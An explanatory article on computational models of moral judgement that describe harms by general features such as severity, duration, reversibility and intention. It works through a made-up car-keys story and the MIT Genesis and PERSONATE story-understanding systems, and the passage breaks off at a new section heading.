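# Representing harms with general features in computational models of moral judgement

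## What does it mean to describe a harm by general features?

A computational model of moral judgement is a computer program, or a procedure precise enough to be programmed, that takes a description of what somebody did and returns a verdict, such as that the act was wrong or excusable. Many of these models use harm to reach a verdict. A harm here is a setback to someone's life, body, freedom, possessions or other interests, as the model represents it. A model can represent a harm by its kind, such as theft or assault. It can also record properties that apply to harms of every kind, such as how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether anyone can undo it and whether anyone intended it. These properties are domain-general features, and a harm's feature profile is the list of its values on all of them.

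People build such models for two reasons. One is to explain how humans make moral judgements. Dylan Holmes, a computer scientist who worked at MIT, says he wants computational models to help us understand how humans think. Dehghani (2009) had a similar aim with MoralDM, a program that models psychologists' findings about moral decisions. The other reason is that machines that act among people may need a way to tell right from wrong, which the field of machine ethics tries to provide.

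People disagree about whether machines need this. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025), a doctoral thesis in philosophy, reviews the usual arguments, including the claim that a machine with moral competence would do less harm than one without. It also sets out the objections of two critics, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who reply that engineers could get the same benefit by making machines safe. In their view, a heart monitor should report its readings, and doctors should make the moral decisions.

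Stenseke also describes a case where the practical and explanatory reasons overlap. A machine cannot follow even the principle "do no harm" unless its program specifies what harm is and which actions and situations count as harm, and whoever writes that program may learn something about morality by doing so. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that we would learn about morality this way, because ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason. Stenseke replies, fairly I think, that this criticism applies to machines that run on ethical theory alone and leaves open what we could learn from models that include the messier things human judgement depends on. A model that uses features such as duration and intention is one of these only if people really do judge by those features, which experiments would have to test.

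The two purposes also call for different tests of success. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people whose attention is taxed can still tell an accident from a deliberate harm, but condemn the accident more harshly than they otherwise would. In an American sample, strong partisans gave less weight to a good excuse when the wrongdoer was from the other side. A model meant to explain people's judgements should reproduce both patterns, but hardly anyone would want them in a machine that makes decisions.

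### A story about car keys

The following example, made up for this reference, will serve throughout:

> Maria wants to drive to her sister's wedding. Dan hides her car keys. Maria misses the wedding.

Most readers immediately see that Dan has done something bad, although the word "harm" doesn't appear in the story. This kind of program reaches the same judgement in four steps.

1. It finds the harms. For this it needs everyday facts, for instance that a car does not start without its keys and that a person who wants to go to a wedding loses something by missing it. With these it can add two harms to the story: Maria loses the use of her car, and she misses the wedding.
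2. It describes them. The loss of the car is mild and short, and Dan can reverse it by handing back the keys. The missed wedding is more severe and nobody can undo it. Dan intended the first harm. Whether he intended the second, or even knew about the wedding, the reader has to guess.
3. It compares them with alternatives, that is, with other things that could have happened. Had Dan left the keys alone, Maria would probably have been at the wedding.
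4. It gives a verdict. On these facts, Dan acted wrongly.

The third step is easy to overlook. Suppose Maria had been drinking heavily. She still loses the use of her car and misses the wedding, so the profiles of the two harms stay the same. But the alternative may now include a crash, and Dan begins to look like a good friend. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the psychological research, gives a clearer example of a father who hurts his daughter by pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection. He knows he is causing her real pain, but he does nothing wrong. A feature profile therefore describes a harm but does not by itself determine how to judge the person who caused it.

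Holmes's doctoral thesis, *Computing moral hypotheticals* (2021), presents the fullest system of this kind, a program that reads short stories and judges them by working out what else might have happened. The program links abstract knowledge about harms to the details of a story and compares outcomes qualitatively by breaking them down into their harmful components. Holmes argues that many pairs of outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is worse but they are not equally bad.

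### Labels and features

PERSONATE, an earlier program from the same group, illustrates domain-specific description. Holmes and Winston (2017) built it on Genesis, a story-understanding system, and present it in *Character-building stories*. Given a story about a girl, Amy, who asks a boy for his ball and later steals food for a friend who has none, PERSONATE predicts what Amy would do if she wanted a toy robot. One of its rules, "Theft", covers a situation in which one person has a thing and another wants it, and lists taking the thing as the means. A separate pattern, "Lawbreaking", matches whenever a character steals.

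This is enough for Amy's story, and PERSONATE was built to predict behaviour, so its failure to weigh harms is not a flaw. But if someone used these labels to judge, a character who broke another child's arm would not match "Lawbreaking", because the pattern covers only stealing. The programmer would have to write a new pattern for assault. Dan fits badly too, because the "Theft" rule applies when the taker wants to have the thing, and Dan just wants Maria not to have her keys. One could add rules for hiding things, locking people in and giving false directions, but each would cover only the cases its author had thought of.

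General features promise a way out of this. Take a harm for which there is no ready label: someone deletes the only recording of a friend's dead mother's voice. There is no injury, and it is a stretch to speak of theft. Yet the loss is permanent, nobody can reverse it, and the person who did it may have meant to. A program that judges by such features could handle the case with no rule about recordings, provided that it can recognise the deletion as a setback in the first place. (That proviso is a large one.)

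Features also make it possible to compare unlike harms. A stolen bicycle and a sprained wrist can both be described by features such as severity and duration, whereas the labels "theft" and "assault" do not indicate which is worse. The comparison may still be inconclusive, as when one harm is more severe and the other lasts longer.

The same vocabulary may be able to describe many kinds of story. Nie, Zhang and colleagues collected stories from 24 cognitive science papers and annotated each with the factors that the papers had investigated, such as whether somebody violated a norm and whether the harm was avoidable. Avoidability, for example, applies to a drowning as well as to a bad debt. This is evidence that researchers can describe very different stories in shared terms, but it does not show that ordinary people think in those terms.

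The last promise is that the program can explain its verdict. If it judges that Dan acted wrongly, it can report that the missed wedding was the graver harm because nobody can undo it, and a reader who disagrees knows which claim to dispute. A feature profile also helps with testing, because it gives an examiner something to inspect besides the verdict. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations of language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text) mainly check whether a model's judgements match those of humans, which may be a poor gauge of moral reasoning. However, the profile explains what the program did, and people may reach the same verdict in a different way or be unable to say how they reached it. Malle recalls the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's observation that many people cannot explain why a moral violation is wrong and say that they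 just know.

Describing a harm by a short list of general features loses information that a label such as "theft" carries. For example, a pickpocket and a traffic warden may each cost a driver fifty pounds. The two harms have the same severity and duration, the driver could get the money back in either case, and both people acted on purpose, but the warden had a right to impose the fine. One can add "the agent was entitled to do it" as another general feature, but this makes the list longer, and it is hard to know in advance how many features it will need.

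It is also not obvious what should count as a harm. Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, argue that harm is a continuum that people perceive intuitively, not an objective matter of reason. If they are right, two readers can disagree about whether Maria was harmed or only disappointed before either has thought about duration or intention, and a program's answer will reflect the perceptions of whoever supplied its knowledge.

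### Which verdict?

So far "the verdict" has meant only that Dan acted wrongly. Psychologists have measured moral judgement with many different questions, and the answers do not always agree. Malle sorts the judgements into four classes and treats punishment separately. The table applies them to Dan. The entries in its last column follow Malle's summary, parts of which he calls speculative, except that the entry on punishment follows Kupfer and colleagues.

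| Verdict | Question about the story | What people mainly draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | How bad is what happened? | The behaviour and the outcome |
| Permissibility | May Dan hide the keys? | The action, usually before anyone has done it |
| Wrongness | Was it morally wrong of Dan to hide them? | The action and Dan's mental states |
| Blame | How much blame does Dan deserve? | The outcome, Dan's part in causing it, his intention and reasons, and whether he could and should have prevented it |
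| Deserved punishment | What penalty should Dan face? | Dan's mental states and, to a large extent, the outcome |

The best-known evidence for separating wrongness from blame comes from the psychologist Fiery Cushman's 2008 experiments, described in *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015). In one of Cushman's stories, Jenny is welding metal next to a partner in a sculpture class. Cushman independently varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed the welding would burn her partner, and whether the partner was burned. Jenny's desire and belief affected how wrong people thought her act was, but the burn made almost no difference. All three factors affected how much blame people thought she deserved.

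In the car keys example, if Dan wants Maria to miss the wedding but she finds a spare key and arrives on time, Cushman's result suggests that people would think his act about as wrong as before and would blame him somewhat less. A model therefore has to specify which harm it describes. It needs the profile of the harm that happened to judge blame, but something more like the profile of the harm that Dan wanted or foresaw to judge wrongness, and these are very different when Maria finds the spare key. If a program computes severity and duration from the actual outcome alone, its output is probably not a judgement of wrongness, even if it is labelled as one.

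The split is less clean than Cushman's experiment suggests. Malle reports that in several studies that varied intention and outcome separately, people ranked the cases in the same order for wrongness as for blame. From least to most severe, the order was no violation, an accident, a failed attempt, and a successful deliberate violation. If wrongness depended only on mental states, people should judge an innocent accident no worse than no violation. One explanation is that people infer from a bad outcome that the person was careless, in which case the outcome affects their judgement partly through their beliefs about the person's mind. Even so, in the studies that compared the two kinds of verdict, outcomes affected judgements of blame more than judgements of wrongness.

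Evidence for a difference between permissibility and wrongness is weaker. In a 2015 experiment, Malle and his colleagues used a trolley dilemma, in which someone can switch a train away from a group of people onto a track where it will kill one person. Of the participants asked whether switching was permissible, 65% said it was. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of those asked whether switching was wrong should have said yes, but 49% did. However, two other teams found that people gave much the same ratings whichever word the question used. Malle suspects this was because those teams asked about completed actions and used rating scales, whereas people normally treat permissibility as a yes-or-no matter. He admits that a proper comparison is still missing.

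This last point affects what a model should output. In a large collection of American English, Malle found "bad" 216 times more often in phrases that express a degree ("how bad", "pretty bad") than in phrases that do not, while for "permissible" and similar words the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5. Blame also comes in degrees. A program that adds severity and duration into a single number can use that number to express how much blame Dan deserves, but it needs another rule, perhaps a threshold, to determine whether he was allowed to hide the keys.

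Punishment depends more on outcomes than other moral judgements do. Kupfer and colleagues cite work by Kneer and Machery, who found that people infer more negligence when a harm is severe, and also punish it more harshly than that inference alone would explain. Children begin to treat accidents as less naughty than deliberate harms by the age of four or five, but the punishments they hand out depend on the outcome until they are about seven. Studies also measure punishment in different ways. Malle lists some that used recommended jail sentences, money taken from another player in a game, and hot chili powder put in someone's drink, and it would be unwise to assume that one set of feature weights fits them all.

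### Written rules and trained models

A person can write a model's knowledge as rules that anyone can read, as Holmes and Winston did with "Theft". For a model trained on examples, the programmer supplies many cases with the verdicts people gave, and a learning procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those verdicts. Either kind of model can use features. A person can write a rule that irreversible harms are worse, or a learning procedure can estimate from people's verdicts how much irreversibility counts.

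## How does a program find the harms in a story?

The harms in the car keys story are unstated, so a program has to add them before it can describe or compare them. Holmes and Winston built PERSONATE on a system called Genesis, which adds them using written rules. Patrick Winston's group at MIT developed Genesis to model how people understand stories, and gave it plot summaries, fairy tales and accounts of international conflicts. *The Genesis Enterprise* (Winston and Holmes, 2018) describes the whole process, from reading a sentence to recognising an unstated theme such as revenge.

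### From English to a graph

Genesis begins with START, Boris Katz's parser for English, which breaks a simple sentence into triples of two things and a relation between them. Genesis turns the triples into an "inner language", a notation with only four building blocks: entities, functions, relations and sequences. For "Macbeth murders Duncan" the result looks like this:

```
(relation murder
  (entity macbeth)
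  (sequence roles (function object (entity duncan))))
```

Genesis represents Macbeth's murder of Duncan as a relation (the murder), an actor (Macbeth), and a list of roles that records Duncan as the object. A longer sentence would add other roles, such as an instrument or a destination. Each entity also has a chain of classes from WordNet, a database of English words that lists a hawk, for instance, as a kind of bird. Genesis uses these classes to distinguish accomplices from weapons. One rule, for living things, identifies Mary as an accomplice in "Peter killed Paul with Mary", and another, for artifacts, identifies the wrench as a weapon in "Peter killed Paul with a wrench".

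Whenever a sentence adds something to the story, Genesis checks its inference rules. There are seven kinds.

| Rule | What Genesis does with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Adds the conclusion whenever the story contains all the conditions | If X kills Y, then Y becomes dead. |
| Explanation | Links two events already in the story, if the second has no known cause | If X angers Y, Y may kill X. |
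| Post hoc ergo propter hoc ("after this, therefore because of this") | Links two events only if one comes right after the other | X becomes Y; Z becomes angry. |
| Abduction | Adds a missing cause as well as the link | If X murders Y, then X must be insane. |
| Presumption | Also adds a supposed cause, but only if the abduction rules have supplied none | X can be greedy because X is evil. |
| Enablement | Adds whatever the action required | X's having a knife enables X's stabbing Y. |
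| Censor | Blocks a conclusion that another rule would add | If X becomes dead, X cannot become unhappy. |

Genesis tries the deduction rules first. If the new event still has no cause, Genesis tries the next four kinds in the order of the table until one provides a cause. Enablement rules apply either way, and a censor rule can stop any other rule from adding a fact.

The result is a graph whose points are events and facts, with lines showing the connections between them. *The Genesis Story Understanding and Story Telling System* (Winston, 2014) shows the graph for a short summary of *Macbeth*. Of the graph's 81 elements, 43 come from the summary and Genesis inferred the other 38.

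What Genesis infers depends on whose common sense the rules represent. For example, only some people accept the abduction rule about insanity. Winston modelled two readers of *Macbeth*, one Western and one Eastern. The Western reader is more likely to attribute Macduff's killing of Macbeth to insanity, while the Eastern reader is more likely to attribute it to Macduff's situation. A program that also assigned blame could reach different verdicts for the two readers, because people often excuse the insane.

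### Revenge in *Macbeth*

Simple rules add harms to the graph. If X kills Y, then X harms Y. If X harms Y, and Y is a friend or relative of Z, then X also harms Z. X also angers anyone X harms.

Genesis then searches the graph for concept patterns, which are descriptions of connected events. The pattern for revenge requires that X's harming Y leads to Y's harming X, and that X and Y are different. Here "leads to" covers any unbroken chain of causes, however many events lie between the two harms. In *Macbeth* the chain runs as follows:

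1. Macbeth murders Lady Macduff, as the summary reports.
2. Macbeth therefore harms Lady Macduff.
3. Lady Macduff is Macduff's wife, which makes her his friend, so Macbeth also harms Macduff.
4. Macbeth therefore angers Macduff.
5. Macduff kills Macbeth, as the summary reports, and Genesis links this to his anger.
6. Macduff therefore harms Macbeth.

The summary does not contain the words "harm" or "revenge". It also gives no reason for the killing, so the link in step 5 comes from the explanation rule in the table. Winston and Holmes recall that an early version of Genesis failed to find revenge in *Macbeth* because, without this rule, there was no complete path from one harm to the other.

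The same pattern matches when a pig eats a dog's food and the dog bites the pig. It also matches the events of 2007, when Estonia insulted Russia by moving a war memorial and then suffered a cyberattack. The pattern is this flexible because it is defined only in terms of harm in general.

But "X harms Y" can stand for an insult or a murder, and the graph does not record which is worse. Winston and Holmes had the same problem with another pattern, "Pyrrhic victory", in which an action first makes someone happy and later brings them harm. Genesis found too many Pyrrhic victories because it did not check whether the later harm outweighed the earlier gain. They solved this by requiring that the later event incapacitate the person, in effect adding severity through a stronger verb. This works for one pattern, but with severity as a feature the program could apply the same distinction to every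 pattern.

Such simple rules also find harms that most readers would not. In Winston's graph, Macduff harms Lady Macbeth by killing her husband, although she has already killed herself. A philosopher might defend the idea that we can harm the dead. But in the graph that Winston and Holmes show for a crime story with much the same plot, the killer also angers the dead wife, which is harder to defend. The censor rule in the table would stop Genesis from concluding that she becomes unhappy, but there was apparently no such rule for anger.

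The reader's loyalties can change the list of harms too. Winston and Holmes gave Genesis the Estonian story twice, once with the sentence "Estonia is my ally" and once with "Russia is my ally". Genesis found the pattern "Aggression of a bully" in the first version and "Teaching a lesson" in the second. Genesis also counts harm to an ally as harm to the reader, so Russia harms the reader in the first version and Estonia does in the second. A programmer who wants an impartial judge should leave such rules out, but a model of how people judge may need them.

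### A moral constraint as a forbidden pattern

A concept pattern can also describe something that a character refuses to do. In PERSONATE, Holmes and Winston define "Theft for personal gain" as a pattern in which X steals Z from Y, and this eventually leads to X enjoying Z. A character who is forbidden to follow this pattern may still steal, but only for someone else's benefit.

PERSONATE uses forbidden patterns to work out what sort of person Amy is, and from that to predict whether she would steal the toy robot or ask for it. Its evidence is that she asked a boy, Jeff, for his ball but stole food for her friend.

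PERSONATE finds the relevant events by looking for actions that serve the same goal. Its rules list stealing and asking as ways to get something another person has, so the events involving the ball and the food are both relevant to the robot. It then considers four candidate characters, each with the methods the character knows and the patterns it avoids.

| Candidate | Known methods | Forbidden pattern | Result for Amy |
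|---|---|---|---|
| Conformist | Theft, asking | Lawbreaking | Rejected, because Amy steals the food |
| Thief | Theft | None | Rejected, because Amy asks for the ball |
| Opportunist | Theft, asking | None | Possible, but ranks below Robin Hood |
| Robin Hood | Theft, asking | Theft for personal gain | Best fit |

The Conformist knows how to steal but never does, so a single theft rules out this candidate. The Thief is ruled out because it knows no way of getting things except stealing, and Amy does. The Opportunist is harder to exclude, because someone without scruples could have done everything Amy did. PERSONATE therefore considers what she could have done instead. If she had stolen Jeff's ball, that would have been theft for personal gain. The program treats her choice to ask as a sign that she avoids such thefts on principle, so it prefers Robin Hood and predicts that she will ask for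 the robot.

A fourth test favours the candidate with fewer methods and constraints, but the program uses it only as a last resort. It matters for Teresa, another girl in the story, who steals the ball from Amy and plays with it. Her theft rules out the Conformist and Robin Hood. The other tests don't separate the two remaining candidates, and the fourth would make her a Thief because a Thief knows fewer methods. Holmes and Winston admit that this may be undesirable. Teresa gets something only once in the story, so there is no reason to think that she never asks.

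The evidence that Amy is a Robin Hood is also weak. She asked for something once, perhaps because Jeff looked likely to say yes. In an informal survey, most people suggested that Amy might steal the robot, since she had stolen before. Holmes and Winston treat this as a first reaction that people revise after more thought. That may be right, but to confirm it they would have to ask people again after giving them time to think.

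Another weakness of this pattern as a way of judging harm is that it covers stealing and enjoyment but not the victim's loss. One could replace "steals Z from Y" with "harms Y" and require that the harm lead to some benefit for X. The new pattern would cover a runner who breaks a rival's arm to win a race. It would also cover a baker who wins customers from the baker next door, if another rule counts lost trade as a harm. A program that forbade both would be far too strict, so it would need more information about each harm than the fact that it happened.

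### The harms in the car keys story

Genesis can go from "kills" to "harms" in one step because killing someone is nearly always a harm to them. But whether hiding something harms anyone depends on what the thing is for and what its owner wanted to do with it.

In his 2017 master's thesis, *Story-enabled hypothetical reasoning*, Holmes used Genesis to model several abilities, including judging actions by their moral alternatives. The program in his doctoral thesis cannot compare a harm that it has failed to find, so it depends on its link between abstract knowledge of harms and the details of a story. The same knowledge has to work for stories as different as escalating revenge and self-defence.

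The following rules show one way to make the connection for Dan and Maria. They imitate the style of Genesis, but they are made up and don't come from Genesis or Holmes's thesis.

Three rules contain knowledge about cars and events:

1. If X hides Y's car keys, then Y becomes unable to drive.
2. If Y wants to drive to E, then Y wants to attend E.
3. If Y wants to drive to E and Y becomes unable to drive, then Y may miss E.

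Two more contain abstract knowledge about losses:

4. If Y wants to do A and Y becomes unable to do A, then Y suffers a loss of freedom.
5. If Y wants to attend E and Y misses E, then Y suffers a loss of opportunity.

A concept pattern then turns losses into harms:

> **Harm:** X's action leads to Y's suffering a loss. Consequently, X harms Y.

The last step has to be a pattern because an ordinary inference rule cannot search for a chain of arbitrary length. In Genesis, a pattern can use the word "consequently" to add a fact to the story when it matches.

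When Dan hides the keys, rule 1 adds that Maria cannot drive. She wanted to drive, so rule 4 adds a loss of freedom. She then misses the wedding, and the story gives no cause. Rule 3, an explanation rule, links the missed wedding to her being unable to drive. Rule 2 adds that she wanted to attend, which allows rule 5 to add a loss of opportunity. The graph now contains two chains that start with Dan's act and end in a loss for Maria, so the pattern matches twice and adds both harms.

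The "may" in rule 3 marks it as an explanation rule, so Genesis links its two events only if both appear in the story and the story gives no other cause. If it were a deduction rule, Genesis would infer that people miss every event they cannot drive to, although Maria might have taken a taxi.

If Dan locked Maria in the house instead, only the first three rules would need to change, and the abstract rules and the pattern would still work. But they would not find the harm in deleting the recording of a dead mother's voice unless the story included the friend's wish to listen to it. Another rule would have to cover the loss of things people value. Rule 4 also finds a harm in every frustrated wish, including a burglar's when the police catch him. This is a setback to his interests by the definition used here, and a later step has to decide that the police did nothing wrong.

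Rule 1 is also too strong, because Maria might have a spare key. Genesis could handle this with a censor rule that blocks the conclusion that a person is unable to drive if they have a spare key. But Genesis checks censor rules only when adding a fact. If the story mentions the spare key after Dan has hidden the first one, the graph already contains Maria's inability to drive and the loss of freedom that follows from it. The program would need a way to withdraw a harm if later facts rule it out.

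### Adapted stories, hand-written rules and no statistical test

Genesis handles stories of up to about 100 sentences, in English simple enough for START. By 2018 the group had prepared about 1,000 stories, most of them a few sentences long. Its members write or adapt every story themselves, because Genesis cannot process prose written for human readers. They also write Genesis's knowledge by hand. Winston and Holmes count a few dozen concept patterns and about 100 inference rules, of which some 70% are deduction rules and 20% are enablement rules. Large collections of everyday facts could supply more rules, but the group still had to edit what it took from them.

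Whoever adapts a story does some of the interpreting in advance. The *Macbeth* summary includes the statements that Duncan's murder leads to Macduff's flight to England and that this flight leads to the murder of Lady Macduff. A reader of the play has to work out both links. Genesis uses both to find a Pyrrhic victory in *Macbeth*, so part of the credit belongs to the person who wrote the summary. The revenge chain depends less on the summary, because it can start from the murder of Lady Macduff and Genesis supplies the remaining links itself.

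Winston and Holmes call their results illustrations, and reserve the word "demonstration" for a system that can process large numbers of ordinary stories, with statistics on what works and what fails. They have not tested Genesis in this way because they want to explain how people understand stories. They add a mechanism only when the program needs it to reproduce something that people do, never merely to make statistical tests possible. They think public test sets will be appropriate once other systems show a similar range of abilities on one common foundation.

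This is a good reason to stay out of question-answering contests, which a program can win with methods that no human uses, but it is a much weaker reason to postpone all statistical tests. Any account of how people understand stories implies predictions about what people will answer, and researchers can check these without building a product. They could take stories that were not used to write the rules, ask readers who harmed whom, and count how often the graph matches their answers.

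The closest example in *The Genesis Enterprise* is a murder story based on a study by Morris and Peng, who asked American and Chinese graduate students what had caused a killing. The Chinese students rated violent American films and television as a cause more than twice as highly as the American students did. Genesis reproduces a simplified form of this difference. When asked whether the murder happened because America glorifies violence, the version that models a Chinese reader answers yes, while the version that models an American reader finds no connection. The answers differ because the programmers gave only the first version the belief that America glorifies violence.

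Winston and Holmes discuss what would count against Genesis. They cite the philosopher Clark Glymour, who criticised the epicycles of early astronomy because they could have fitted any motion, even planets that travelled along the sides of squares. A good model should exclude behaviour that never occurs. They write that Genesis would be falsified if it behaved in a way that no human would, and that they have observed no such behaviour. But in their own crime story, Genesis concludes that the dead wife becomes angry, which looks like a counterexample because hardly any reader would conclude this. They could remove the mistake by adding another censor rule. But if they can repair every mistake this way, Genesis's success on stories they have already worked on is weak evidence that people think the same way, or that Genesis would find the harms in a new story.

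## Which features describe a harm, and do people judge by them?

The rules made up for the car keys story identify two harms but record both as "Dan harms Maria". To judge Dan, a program also needs information about what each harm was like. Holmes breaks outcomes into harmful components and compares them without numbers, which is possible only if the program has some description of each component. There are many candidates for that description, some more than two hundred years old.

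### Bentham, Jones and Gert

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, wanted lawmakers to be able to estimate how much pleasure and pain an act would cause. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he listed seven dimensions of a pleasure or pain: its intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, extent (the number of people who feel it), fecundity and purity. Fecundity is the chance that more of the same will follow, as when one injury leads to another. Purity is the chance that the opposite will not follow, so the pain of a hard climb is impure if the climber then enjoys the view.

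Thomas Jones, who studied business ethics, drew up a similar list in 1991 to explain why people at work treat some issues as moral but hardly notice the moral side of others. He proposed that issues differ in "moral intensity", which has six components.

| What the feature measures | Bentham | Jones |
|---|---|---|
| How bad the harm is | Intensity | Magnitude of consequences |
| How long it lasts | Duration | Not listed separately |
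| How likely it is | Certainty | Probability of effect |
| How soon it comes | Propinquity | Temporal immediacy |
| How many people it affects | Extent | Concentration of effect |
| What follows from it | Fecundity and purity | Not listed |
| How close the agent feels to the victims | Not listed | Proximity |
| How far people agree that the act is wrong | Not listed | Social consensus |

Bentham and Jones treat the number of people harmed differently. For Bentham, a pain is worse when more people feel it. Jones includes the total harm in magnitude, and adds that a given total is more intense when fewer people bear it. For Jones, then, taking £1,000 from each of five pensioners is more intense than taking £1 from each of 5,000.

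Severity, probability, timing and the number of victims appear in both lists. Probability and timing are most useful before anyone has acted, since by the end of the car keys story Maria has certainly missed the wedding. They still matter for judging what Dan could have expected when he hid the keys.

Social consensus is a poor feature for a model of moral judgement because it is a summary of people's verdicts. A program that used it would be partly copying the answer it was supposed to work out.

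Bernard Gert, an American moral philosopher, listed kinds of harm instead of dimensions. His basic harms are death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. A list like this helps a program to recognise harms, whereas Bentham's and Jones's lists help it to describe them. Maria's loss of her car is a loss of freedom. Missing her sister's wedding would have to be a loss of pleasure, although this seems an incomplete description. Theft is not on the list, but a stolen bicycle still counts as a harm because its owner can no longer go where she wants or enjoy the ride.

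Neither Bentham's seven dimensions nor Jones's six components include reversibility or intention. Bentham discusses intention at length, but in a separate chapter, as a property of acts.

### Duration

"How long did the harm last?" can refer to the length of the event or the length of its effects. A punch takes less than a second, but the broken nose may take weeks to heal. A dull lecture might last longer than the punch and have no effects later that day.

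For most harms, how long the effects last matters more than how long the event lasts, but it is harder to measure because it is often unclear when the effects end. Maria's sister's wedding lasts an afternoon, but Maria may regret missing it for years, and her sister may still bring it up after Maria has stopped caring. A programmer therefore has to choose which effects count. One workable rule is to measure how long the victim remains worse off in the respect that made the event a harm, and to record any later trouble, such as a quarrel with the sister, as a separate harm with its own duration.

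Duration also affects how a model should define severity. If "severe" means "bad overall", severity already includes duration, and a program that adds duration as a separate feature will count it twice. It is better to define severity as how bad the harm is at a given moment. On this definition, a migraine can be more severe than a mild backache even if the backache lasts a month and causes more suffering in total.

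### Reversibility

Reversibility has a precise definition in automated planning, the branch of computer science concerned with programs that find sequences of actions to reach a goal. These programs represent the world as a state, a list of the facts that are true at one moment, and an action changes some of those facts. An action that changes state *s* into state *s′* is reversible in *s* if some sequence of actions leads from *s′* back to *s*.

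Stealing money usually passes this test. Before the theft Maria has £50, and afterwards Dan has it. Dan can make "Maria has £50" true again by handing over money, which requires only that he has some. Even if he burns the banknotes, he can earn another £50 and give her that, because the state does not specify which notes she has. The only recording of a dead mother's voice could not be replaced in this way.

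Missing a wedding fails the test because Maria can attend only while the wedding is taking place, and once it is over, no action can make "the wedding is taking place" true again. Her sister could hold a second party, which might console Maria but would not restore the earlier state.

The definition is too strict to apply to harms as it stands, so a programmer has to loosen it. If the state includes the time, no action is reversible, because nothing can restore an earlier time. If it includes memories, Dan cannot reverse the theft, because Maria will remember it. The test gives sensible answers only when the state contains the facts that the harm concerns and leaves out most others. Someone has to choose those facts, and a different choice can change the answer. For example, Dan can reverse the theft by returning the keys if the state includes only Maria's ability to drive, but not if it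 also includes the hours in which she could not drive.

The test also gives only a yes or no, so it treats a harm that Dan can undo in a minute the same as one that would take a town ten years to repair. A model could record the length of the shortest sequence of actions that would undo the harm, and who would have to carry it out. Whether Dan can put things right himself or leaves that to Maria seems relevant to his blame.

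It is tempting to treat irreversibility as very long duration, but the two come apart. A stolen bicycle may never come back although the thief could return it any day. A bruise fades within two weeks although nobody can do anything to remove it. (If the planner counts waiting as an action, the bruise becomes reversible, which is another choice for the programmer.)

### Intention

Whether Dan "intended" the missed wedding depends on how it fitted into what he was doing. Four versions of the story show the main possibilities:

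- **End:** Dan dislikes Maria and wants her to miss the wedding. He has no further aim.
- **Means:** Dan wants Maria to stay at home and look after his dog, which she will do only if she cannot get to the wedding.
- **Foreseen side effect:** Dan hides the keys so that his teenage son cannot take the car. He knows that Maria will miss the wedding and does it anyway.
- **Accident:** Dan puts the keys in a drawer while tidying up and has no idea that Maria needs them.

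To separate a means from a side effect, one can imagine that Maria gets a lift to the wedding. This would ruin Dan's plan for the dog, where the harm is a means, but would not affect his plan for the car, where the harm is a side effect.

Cushman and Young (2011) studied why people judge a harm more severely when it is a means to a greater good than when it is a side effect. They found that the distinction affects moral judgements largely through people's beliefs about intention, and that it also affects non-moral judgements. If this is right, a model needs a good general account of when people call something intentional, and may not need a special moral rule about means.

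Such an account is hard to give. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, mentions a standard philosophical definition on which an outcome is intentional if the agent wanted it and foresaw it. Other philosophers add that it must come about in the way the agent planned. Suppose Dan hides the keys so that Maria will miss the wedding, and she misses it because she falls downstairs while looking for them. Dan wanted and expected her to miss it, but not by falling downstairs. Cushman cites some evidence that this difference affects people's moral judgements.

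The four versions also leave out the case in which a person wants a harm but doesn't foresee it. In one of Cushman's examples, a host serves a guest cake, hoping that it is poisonous but not believing that it is. Cushman thinks the host has done nothing wrong, but that serving a cake one believes to be poisonous is wrong even without any wish to hurt the guest.

People's views about intention also depend partly on whether the outcome is bad. Kupfer and colleagues describe the philosopher Joshua Knobe's studies, in which people called a side effect intentional if it damaged the environment but not if it helped the environment. A program that determines whether Dan acted intentionally before it evaluates how bad the result was would not capture this effect.

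All this makes intention unlike the other features. Severity and duration describe what happened to Maria, and one could fill them in without knowing that Dan exists. Cushman (2015), in *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality*, breaks the everyday idea of intentional action down into causal links, which connect what a person believes and wants with what that person does and what happens as a result. Intention is therefore a fact about how Dan is connected to the missed wedding. (Bentham makes a similar point about fecundity and purity, which he says are strictly properties of the act and not of the pain.)

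A model can record a harm's duration on the harm itself, but it should record intention on the link between each person and the harm, because two people can contribute to the same harm with different intentions. Suppose Dan hides the keys out of spite, and Maria's brother, who had promised her a lift as a precaution, oversleeps. Maria misses a wedding, which Dan intended and her brother did not, so a single value for "intended" would be wrong for one of them.

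Failed attempts are harder to represent. If Maria finds her spare key, the graph contains no missed wedding to link Dan to, so the program has to represent a harm that exists only in his plan. It may need to represent the planned harm even when a harm does occur, because Dan may have intended a much smaller harm than the one he caused.

### The profiles of Maria's two harms

With these definitions, the two harms in the car keys story might have the following profiles.

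| Feature | Loss of the car | Missed wedding |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Loss of freedom | Loss of an opportunity |
| Severity | Mild | Considerable |
| Length of the event | Until Maria gets the keys back | An afternoon |
| Length of the effects | None once she has the keys | Perhaps years |
| Reversible? | Yes, if Dan returns the keys | No |
| Who suffers | Maria | Maria, and probably her sister |
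| Likelihood after Dan hides the keys | Nearly certain | High, unless Maria finds another way |
| Dan's relation to it | Intended, as an end or a means | Unknown |

The story provides very little of this information. It doesn't say how long Maria went without her keys or how close she is to her sister. A reader who knew that the sisters had not spoken for ten years would fill in the right-hand column differently.

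The table also shows how easily a program could count the same loss twice. An afternoon without a car is normally a small nuisance, but it was serious for Maria because she had a wedding to go to. The second column already covers the wedding, so if the program also rated losing the car as more severe because of it, it would count the wedding against Dan twice.

The entry that matters most for judging Dan is the one marked "unknown". A program could leave it open and give a conditional verdict, for example that Dan deserves much more blame if he knew about the wedding. People often assume an answer instead. Guglielmo points out that people who hear that someone expected to cause harm tend to infer that she wanted to. What people know about someone's character also affects their judgement. In a study by Mark Alicke that Kupfer and colleagues describe, a driver caused an accident while speeding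 home to hide something. People thought the driver more reckless or selfish if he was hiding cocaine than if he was hiding an anniversary present, although he drove the same way and caused the same accident.

### Do people judge by these features?

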